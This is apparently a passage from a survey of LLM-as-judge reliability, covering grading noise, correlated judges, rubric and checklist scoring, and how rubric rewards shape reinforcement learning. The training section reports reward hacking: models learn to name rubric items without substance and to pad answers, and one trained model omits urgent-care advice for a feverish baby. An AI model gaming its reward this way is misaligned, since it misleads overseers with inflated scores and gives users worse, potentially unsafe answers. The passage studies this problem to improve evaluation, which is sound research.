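The system under test can also add more noise than its judge. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, collected three sets of answers from each of three chatbots to 120 questions about office documents. They graded each set three times, using three judge models that voted on 5,414 yes-or-no claims. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the score had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers and 0.15 between gradings of the same set. Across the three chatbots,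 the standard deviation between sets of answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times that between gradings. For this benchmark, collecting new answers makes more sense than grading the old ones again. But these scores average thousands of majority votes, so individual verdicts may be far less stable.

### Averaging several grades

Averaging reduces the variance of a grade but not its bias. Suppose an answer deserves a 6 out of 10, and every judge gives it one point too many on average because it is long. Each grade also contains independent noise with a variance of 2.25, a typical swing of 1.5 points. The expected squared error of one grade is 1² + 2.25 = 3.25. Averaging nine grades reduces the variance to 2.25 / 9 = 0.25, so the expected squared error falls to 1.25. Averaging a thousand grades still leaves it just above 1, because the average remains about one point too high.

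In practice the noise isn't independent either. If judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then k judges reduce noise only as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r with nine models from seven families, which decided whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. In the example above, this correlation would leave 2.25 / 2.18 = 1.03 of noise instead of 0.25. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

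All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best judge did better than the majority vote. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

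More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judge set-ups based on five smaller models had a correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to between three and four independent judges. That greater independence did not make up for their lower accuracy. The majority vote of the three stronger models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten weaker judges, with ties counted as wrong.

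A panel can be useful even if it is worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 independent votes but still did better than any single member. Using a panel also means nobody has to know which judge is best, which can be found out only by testing the judges on answers with trusted labels.

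Averaging can remove only errors that vary between grades. With repeat runs of one judge, that is just the run-to-run noise. Kim and colleagues averaged each judge's scores from the normal and reversed scales, which can also cancel some of the effect of the numbering. Agreement with human ratings improved in 13 of 14 cases, but usually only slightly, and part of the gain may come from using two runs instead of one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged scores from three different models, which reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Some of the models had opposite biases, which partly canceled.

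No kind of averaging removes a bias that all the judges share. A preference for long answers may be one such bias. In Anand's study, length accounted for 13% to 17% of the differences between systems' scores on the public benchmarks, though some longer answers may have been better. If the whole panel gives long answers an extra point, a fixed correction can subtract it, but working out how much to subtract requires answers whose true grades are already known.

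## Grading experiments: one overall score against separate criteria added up

A judge can rate an answer on every item of a rubric and also give it an overall score. If the overall score follows from the rubric, a formula should predict it from the ratings. If no formula can, the judge may be using considerations that the rubric leaves out, weighting the items differently from one answer to the next, or scoring inconsistently.

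### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the strength of this link "schematic adherence". Four judges compared pairs of answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. In a single response, each judge rated the comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Feuer and colleagues fitted a linear formula to each judge's verdicts:

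overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error.

They also fitted a more flexible formula that added the squares and products of the ratings. For each formula they computed

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the overall verdicts from their mean),

which is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the formula explains. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values.

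| Judge | R², linear formula | R², flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The linear R² is the square of Rs, the measure of steadiness in the lens equation. It was 0.59 for Goldberg's typical psychologist. Only GPT-4o-mini had a higher value, even though the model judges' formulas used the judges' own ratings, while the psychologists' formulas used test scores supplied by someone else. All four models are old, and current ones may follow their own ratings more closely.

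A low R² shows that no single formula of this kind reproduces the judge's verdicts, but the verdicts may still be as good as a sum of the ratings or better, because they may reflect something valid that the rubric omits. The instructions also told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the given subject. If a judge went by correctness alone on half the requests and by style alone on the other half, and the two ratings were unrelated, its R² would be only 0.5 even though its verdicts contained no noise.

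A high R² doesn't prove that the grading was careful. If a judge formed an overall impression first and then filled in matching ratings, R² would also be close to 1. The data show signs of this halo effect, since the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. It seems unlikely that correctness and style are so closely related, even though better chatbots may be better at most things.

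When Feuer and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, the five ratings explained more than 99% of the variation in the ranking scores. They argue that the ranking hides how uncertain the verdicts are. However, a ranking based on hundreds of requests can be sound even if many individual verdicts are unreliable.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the unexplained part of the verdicts as a bias. Its method pulls a judge's scores closer together and adds random noise, which limits how much the bias is likely to move the scores. This makes sense for a bias toward certain formatting, which should not affect a grade, but less sense for the unexplained part of a verdict, because some of it may be good judgment.

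### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, and a model judge checks the answer against five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the installation cost of both systems | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Compares their running costs | 4 | No | 0 |
| Explains that insulation matters | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Cites sources | 2 | Yes | 2 |
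| Mentions a subsidy that does not exist | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 14, so the answer scores (5 + 0 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 14 = 0.43. When asked for one overall grade, the same judge gives the answer 8 out of 10 because it is clear and well organized.

The sum looks more trustworthy here, since an invented subsidy could cost the user a lot of money and is easy to overlook in a fluent answer. But if the user had said they already knew the running costs, the second criterion would be irrelevant, and the score without it would be 6/10, or 0.60. A judge reading the whole exchange might take this into account, but the formula would still count the criterion.

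A rubric makes the judge look for specific features, such as an invented subsidy, and fixes how much each one counts. In this example, checking for the features matters more than how they are weighted. With equal weights, the score would be (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.50, only slightly higher than before. If the judge failed to notice that the subsidy was invented, the weighted score would rise to 10/14, or 0.71. Most experiments on rubrics change both what the judge looks at and how the verdicts are combined, so they cannot show which change helped.

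### Yes-or-no checklists

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced a single score with a checklist. To grade the fluency of a summary, for example, they divided fluency into parts such as grammar and readability, then wrote yes-or-no questions about each part, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o added more questions and removed redundant or irrelevant ones. A judge then answered the questions. Every question counted equally, and the score was the share of yeses, so 15 out of 20 gave 0.75.

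The test used 12 judges and a set of news summaries and chatbot conversations that people had already rated. The main comparison was with G-Eval, a widely used method that asks the judge for a single score on each quality. On the summaries, the checklist scores had a higher rank correlation with people's ratings than G-Eval's scores did for all 12 judges, though usually by less than 0.1. On the conversations, the checklist scores had the higher correlation for 10 of the 12.

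The judges that did worst with a single score tended to gain the most from the checklist. On the summaries, the judges' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 under G-Eval and from 0.41 to 0.55 with the checklist. The checklist also raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45. Choosing the right judge mattered much less with a checklist, which is useful for anyone who can't test several judges first. But the 12 judges were models from around 2024, and the best of them gained very little.

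Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, had four newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, grade summaries by the same method. They measured how far the scores were from people's average ratings, so a method could rank the summaries well and still do badly if its scores were too high or too low. For coherence, the share of yes answers was further from people's ratings than a single score was. They then fitted decision trees to predict people's ratings from the pattern of yes and no answers. The trees were the most accurate method for all four qualities they tested.

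The comparison gives the fitted combination an advantage, however, because it was fitted to half of the rated summaries and the single score was not. Recalibrating the single score might have closed some of the gap. The fitted combination also raised agreement between judges from 0.84 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Part of that increase may have come from the fitting, because fitted predictions tend to cluster around the average rating, which makes any two judges look more alike.

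In both of these studies, code or a fitted formula turned the answers into a score. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) left that step to the judge. Each of eight judges went through a checklist written by GPT-4o and then gave its own final verdict, much as an evaluator does in structured professional judgment. When picking the better of two answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Using the checklist only on pairs where a judge had been inconsistent made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

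When the task was to score single answers from 1 to 5, the checklist made no significant difference in any of the 48 cases. One explanation is that a checklist helps less if the judge can ignore it when choosing a score. But people's scores on this task were not very consistent, with reported correlations between raters of 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones, so an improvement in the judges would have been hard to detect.

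### Partial credit

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,593 criteria written by people to grade long research reports from three AI systems. Each criterion had a weight from −5 to 5. The judge marked it satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, which counted for all, half or none of its weight. Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three model judges with those of nine human annotators.

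Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the annotators by macro F1, which is 1 if the judge sorts every criterion into the same category as the annotators. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three categories, and rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making the scores more informative.

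Merging the categories could by itself produce much of this increase of about 20 points. Random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three equally common categories and 0.50 with two. Merging also removes some disagreements without improving any verdict. If a judge and an annotator disagree on 25 of 100 criteria, and 12 of those disagreements are between "partially" and "not", merging those two categories leaves 13 disagreements.

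Dropping partial credit may still be reasonable, because it simplifies the rubric and did not change the ranking of the three research systems. But it discards information. An answer that gives the running costs of a heat pump but not of a boiler is more useful than one that gives neither. It might be better to split such a criterion in two, so that each part has a yes-or-no answer.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement with the annotators. Adding short examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points. These comparisons kept the number of categories the same, so they are better evidence than the comparison on partial credit.

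### Splitting an answer into claims

Another way to break up a judgment is to divide the answer into separate claims and check each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this works better than judging the answer as a whole when both methods have about equally detailed instructions. The LLM judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

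In one version, the judge split the candidate into claims and looked for each in the reference. Another version did the reverse, looking for the reference's claims in the candidate. In the holistic version, the judge considered correctness, completeness and unsupported details together, without listing claims. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

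| Judge | Splits the candidate | Holistic | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Splitting the candidate worked badly because the list of claims didn't show what the answer had left out. Zhang had made the incomplete answers by keeping half of each correct answer, so every claim in them could be true. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of these answers as incomplete when it split the candidate, and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting both was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, and it used more text.

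On questions that call for a list of answers, the holistic version again beat splitting the candidate, by 2 to 7 points, and did about as well as splitting the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the candidate matched or beat the holistic version for every judge, with a lead of at most about 3 points. Checking claims one by one may help a judge notice a contradiction, but it helps with an omission only if the list includes what the answer left out.

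The result also depends on what counts as a good answer. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers and accepted nine that the original labels treated as incomplete. One gave the date when the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, which seemed correct to Zhang although the reference also covered its passage. By Zhang's labels, splitting the candidate did best, followed by the holistic version and then splitting the reference. The differences were only a few answers, and one person did the labeling, but the results show that the best method for testing completeness may not be the best for testing correctness.

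The judge gave the final verdict in every version, so Zhang's experiment compares ways of directing a judge's attention, not ways of combining its findings. Code could instead have returned "partially supported" whenever the judge listed a missing claim, which might have helped when the judge found an omission and then disregarded it.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording makes judges more accurate. They divided three rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, apply them to a sample of answers. A language model then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed about most and, as a control, an equal number of other criteria chosen at random.

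On news summaries, the targeted rewriting raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Rewriting the randomly chosen criteria had almost no effect. But agreement with expert ratings did not improve; the rank correlation changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

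The new wording may have led the judges to share an interpretation that the experts did not have. The experts had rated the summaries under the original guidelines, so a rewritten criterion could be clearer but further from what they had in mind. In all three data sets, agreement with people was slightly lower after targeted rewriting than after random rewriting, though each difference could be due to chance.

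This weakens one argument for rubrics. CheckEval's large gain in agreement between judges is good evidence that its scores depend less on the choice of judge, but not that they are more accurate. The evidence for accuracy is the smaller gain in correlation with people's ratings.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), one judge's task-quality scores had a correlation of 0.418 with human scores, which leaves 1 − 0.418² = 83% of the variation in the human scores unexplained. A formula fitted to the scores of all the judges reduced the unexplained share to 55%. Some of that remainder is presumably noise in the human scores, which no judge could predict, and the formula could not supply distinctions that none of the judges had made.

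### Changing only the combination

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested the last step of rubric grading, which combines verdicts on separate criteria into a score. They took 1,500 cases with criteria written by experts, collected a judge's verdict on each criterion, and kept the verdicts fixed while code combined them in four ways. The simplest method gave each criterion a weight based on an importance rating from 1 to 5. The other three grouped related criteria and combined them group by group, adjusted the weights by a published method, or did both. The table shows how often each method picked the answer that people preferred.

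| Combination | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Combined group by group | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Adjusted weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Adjusted weights, group by group | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No alternative beat the simplest method by more than 0.3 points, and some did slightly worse. One would expect this from Dawes's work on weights, since answers that meet one criterion often meet others too. But the simplest method already used importance weights, so the experiment did not test whether equal weights would do as well. It also did not test having the judge combine the verdicts itself.

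Qian and colleagues conclude that the choice of criteria matters more than the method of adding them up. Their evidence is mixed. In one experiment, they revised the criteria to be more meaningful and better at separating good answers from bad ones, which raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.9%. Their complete method for writing rubrics made a larger difference. It builds a rubric in stages, tests the criteria on sample answers and removes those that overlap. They compared it with a rubric that a model wrote in one step from the request alone, and with a judge that simply picked the better answer.

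| Test set | Judge picks directly | Quick rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

The judge's direct choice beat the quick rubric on three of the six sets and lost on the other three. The refined rubric beat the direct choice on all six, by 1 to 10 points. These figures come from the inventors of the refined method, who had reason to tune it well. Even so, they suggest that a rubric is not automatically better than an overall verdict. A carelessly chosen list of criteria can leave out what makes one answer better, and adding up the verdicts consistently does not correct that omission.

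Essays may be a relatively favorable case for overall scores. Teachers often give an essay one overall mark, so a model's overall score is the same kind of judgment, while a sum of criteria may reward qualities the teachers cared less about. But according to Han and Kim's summary, Huynh and colleagues found that people and model judges tended to agree more on essays and instruction following when the model considered each criterion in a separate request, and less as the rubric became more complex. A few well-chosen criteria might therefore match or beat an overall score where a long list would not. Large differences between methods are hard to establish on essays because human marks can be as noisy as those in the set of language learners' essays discussed earlier.

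### Accuracy on single criteria

A score added up from separate criteria is only as good as the verdicts on those criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether an answer had followed one part of its instructions. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not, so guessing scores 50%. Judges scored between 64% and 90% on the easier cases and between 56% and 85% on the harder ones, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both near the bottom.

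These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria, because Pan and colleagues kept a criterion only if four models had at first disagreed about it. On a set of cases that people had labeled, the same four models were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. The labels for the harder cases were also imperfect. Models produced them, and people agreed with only 85% of a sample of 160. One of the two models that decided these labels was o3, which also had the highest score on the harder cases. Stronger judges are now available and may do better.

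Medical criteria are difficult even for recent judges. In Han and Kim's study, the majority verdict of the five judges had a macro F1 between 0.62 and 0.69 against the majority view of physicians, depending on how the criteria were worded. The lowest score came from the benchmark's official instructions, which ask for an explanation before the verdict, though Pan and colleagues found that explicit reasoning improved accuracy. The low score may be due to other differences between the instructions rather than the request for an explanation.

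The studies also differ on whether a judge should see one criterion at a time. Pan and colleagues found that showing criteria separately was more accurate than giving the judge the whole list. Lee and colleagues noticed no real difference in a pilot experiment, so they asked several questions at once to save money. Contested criteria like those in RubricEval may need closer attention than questions about spelling.

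Identifying exactly which criteria an answer violates is much harder than judging most criteria correctly. Qian and colleagues took answers that met every criterion and edited each so that it violated just one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified that criterion and no other in 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 34%. Even a judge that is right about each criterion 95% of the time would get all 20 criteria in a rubric right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

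A score can be useful even if some of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose all criteria count equally and a judge gets each one wrong with probability e, whether or not the answer meets it. If an answer truly meets a share t of the criteria, its expected score is

t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + (1 − 2e)t.

With an error rate of 10%, an answer that deserves 0.80 gets 0.74 on average, and one that deserves 0.60 gets 0.58. The better answer still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. With an error rate of 25%, the gap is only half its true size, so chance can more easily reverse the order.

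The errors do more damage when they favor one kind of answer. If a judge tends to accept confident but unsupported statements, a system that makes many of them will gain points on many criteria. Adding more criteria of the same kind will not cancel this error. The error may also be harder to notice than in a single overall grade, because a score from 20 separate verdicts looks precise.

### Criteria that code can check

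Some criteria don't need a model judge. Code can count the words in an answer, check that a file has the right format, compare a number with the correct one, or run a program's tests. These checks take little compute, give the same result every time, and aren't affected by a confident tone.

Model judges can be weak at checking precise instructions. On such instructions in Qian and colleagues' comparison, a judge choosing directly between two answers was right 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance, and neither rubric did much better. Code can easily check many of these instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on a certain word, so a rubric can send those items to code and leave the rest to the judge. Some benchmarks already do this, according to Pan and colleagues.

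Code can check only a limited range of criteria. Han and Kim planned to move as many of their 75 criteria as possible to four automatic checks, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting errors and overlap with the source text. The model that sorted the criteria classified none of them as suitable for these checks. A larger set of checks might have covered a few, but there is no obvious way for a program to test qualities such as coherence and relevance.

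Code can reject correct answers when it checks something slightly different from what people want. A program that looks for "0.75" will reject "three quarters", and one that expects an alphabetical list may reject the right items in another order. Software tests can also reject correct work if they require an error message or function name that wasn't in the instructions.

In Zhang's study, for example, a program shortened 100 complete answers to create incomplete ones for an additional test. It split each answer wherever a period was followed by a space, kept the first third of the pieces and added a period at the end. In 25 cases this left the whole answer with an extra period, but the program still labeled it incomplete. A judge that correctly called one of these answers complete lost a point. A person reading a few dozen of the shortened answers would probably have spotted the problem,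 and changing the program would have fixed all 25. A model judge could also review the answers that code rejects, though it might then let through some that deserved to fail.

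## Training experiments: what happens when a system learns to raise its score

A flawed rubric does limited harm when it grades existing answers, because its errors only make the comparison between systems noisier or slightly biased. But developers also use rubric scores to train models, and then any error that favors a certain kind of answer encourages the model to write more answers of that kind.

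In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, often 8 or 16. A judge scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose seven answers score 0.60 and the eighth scores 0.70, only because the judge gave credit for a warning that the answer merely hinted at. Training then makes hinting more likely, and after a few hundred rounds an error that affected one answer in eight may affect most answers.

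*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise mostly slows learning, because it pushes the model in no consistent direction. Bias pushes in a consistent direction, and exploiting it, which is called reward hacking, may be easier for a model than writing better answers. Errors among the best answers may matter most, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace the problem to rewards that don't distinguish excellent answers from great ones.

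Training also weakens Dawes's case for simple sums, which depends on strengths tending to occur together. Existing medical answers that recommend fluids and rest, for example, may also tend to explain when to see a doctor. But a model in training can learn to meet the easy criteria without the hard ones, and meeting the easy criteria is then no longer a good sign of quality.

### Rubrics as Rewards

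Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical requests and, separately, about 20,000 science requests. For each request, a stronger model looked at a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers in one of several ways, including these:

- **Weighted sum:** the judge gave a yes or no on each criterion, and code computed the weighted share of yeses. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted 0.9.
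- **Overall score with the rubric:** the judge read all the criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10.
- **Overall score without a rubric:** the judge gave a score from 1 to 10 after seeing only the request and the answer.

Training on the overall score with the rubric produced the best model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, this model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with rubric-free scoring. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. Training on the weighted sum also improved the original model, but by less.

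Unlike the human experts discussed earlier, the judge did better when it also combined the criteria into an overall score. The criteria were still useful. In another test, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training without a rubric reached 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%.

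GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench results, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem. HealthBench mostly measures how many listed criteria an answer meets, so it could miss harm that the criteria don't mention.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for that harm by training Qwen3-4B on medical requests, with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. It reports two HealthBench scores, both graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is the score on each case's own criteria, which resembles the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training.

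Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers also became about four times as long. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

One test request was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. The first required that advice on emergency care be suitably urgent and not lost in wordy text. The second required the model either to find out the facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or to give advice for each likely situation.

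A weighted sum can reward such an answer because points on one criterion make up for points lost on another. Suppose a rubric for this request has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when the baby needs urgent care | 8 | No | Yes |
| Asks how old the baby is | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | Yes | No |
| Recommends fluids | 4 | Yes | No |

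Both answers score 12/20, or 0.60, although the long one leaves out the advice on urgent care, which the parent needs most. A small model may get that advice wrong because it takes medical reasoning, but it can easily add a sentence about fluids to any answer. Training on this score therefore favors adding the sentence.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, also on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

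### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting each case's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if all its criteria hold. Let qᵢ be 1 if criterion i holds and 0 if it does not, where a criterion about a fault holds if the answer avoids the fault. Let W be the total weight of the criteria in a group. The score is then

sum over groups of (W × product of the group's qᵢ) / sum over groups of W.

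In the fever example, suppose the first two criteria form one group, worth 12 points, and the last two form another, worth 8. The long answer now scores 8/20 = 0.40 and the short one still scores 0.60. The model can still partly make up for failing one group by passing another.

Each group also has a failure clause: if an answer meets a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care, the group loses all its points. These clauses cover faults that the original criteria missed. For example, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points, but lowered the reward by 5.8 points when the groups had failure clauses.

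The researchers trained two sizes of model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Appropriateness, 4B | Coverage, 4B | Appropriateness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 62.5 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 | 40.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| One overall score with the rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 | 47.6 |

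In the smaller model, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so how the score combines criteria matters. The overall score did about as well as the rewritten groups. But the original model still gave the most appropriate answers at both sizes, even though they covered less.

The grouped method of combining verdicts is only partly mechanical, because the judge decides whether a whole group holds and code only adds up the groups. Strictness doesn't seem to be essential, since giving groups partial credit produced an appropriateness of 36.3. In all the better methods, no criterion could earn points on its own.

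The researchers also trained the smaller model to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and this avoided the collapse. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage about matched that of the rewritten groups. These results may partly reflect the quality of the answers it copied, and its performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on a medical exam. Still, they suggest that a rubric can be safe for choosing among a few finished answers even when it is unsafe as a target for hundreds of rounds of training.

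### Other possible causes of the collapse

Answer length doesn't explain the collapse. When the researchers halved the maximum length, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers that were 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1.

The choice of grader doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, a grader from the same family as the training judge found a loss of only 8.2 points in appropriateness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a loss of 28.1. A developer who relied on that grader would have missed most of the loss.

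Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its original version. A small penalty lowered coverage without restoring much appropriateness. A large one brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but left coverage at only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

Criteria missing from the rubric are a more serious rival explanation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar reversal. Three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical requests when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics explains the reversal, because 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and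 only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains evidence for this view. Adding one criterion to the weighted sum, that the answer should stay on topic and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so the comparison favors it, but missing criteria and compensation probably both contribute. Adding the criterion to the rewritten groups raised appropriateness further, to 43.1. *RubricArmor* (2026) extends this approach by repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

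Judges' mistakes on individual criteria add to the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that a model newly satisfied during training, according to the training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The reversal in preferences still occurred with this better judge, so greater accuracy on each criterion did not prevent it.

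The collapse also depends on the task. On a common test of appropriateness, training on a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, and nobody has established why. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them, or using an overall score, recovered at most 3.2 points, so the way criteria are combined does not fully explain the drop there.

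*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also found no systematic decline when it trained a model on the simple share of expert-written criteria it met. The paper inspected only a sample of answers, so this is weak evidence. But the task was following detailed instructions, where meeting the criteria is close to the goal itself. A long list of requirements is a better target when the user wants every item on it.

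### Exploiting an overall score

A model can learn the preferences of a judge that gives one overall score, even without a checklist to work through. Preferences about length and style are the best documented. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a model trained with a rubric-free scorer did very well in head-to-head comparisons, but its result fell by 4.8 percentage points when the comparison controlled for style, while the result of a model trained on rubric-guided preferences rose by 2.8 points.

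The bias can go in either direction. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training on a single score that favored short answers made the model's answers 35% shorter. Training on a version of the score fully corrected for length made them 34% longer instead. Neither change was a sign that the answers were more correct.

Giving the judge a rubric does not remove this weakness. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on overall scores from five judges that all used the same rubrics. Answers grew much longer under several of the judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the original model. The gap between the highest and lowest of the trained models' scores was about half the best one's gain over the original.

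Averaging the scores of two judges gave 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. A mechanical rule for combining their overall judgments reached 0.364, better than either judge or the simple average. The rule gave more weight to the judge that was more confident in its rating and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed.

### Changing the formula

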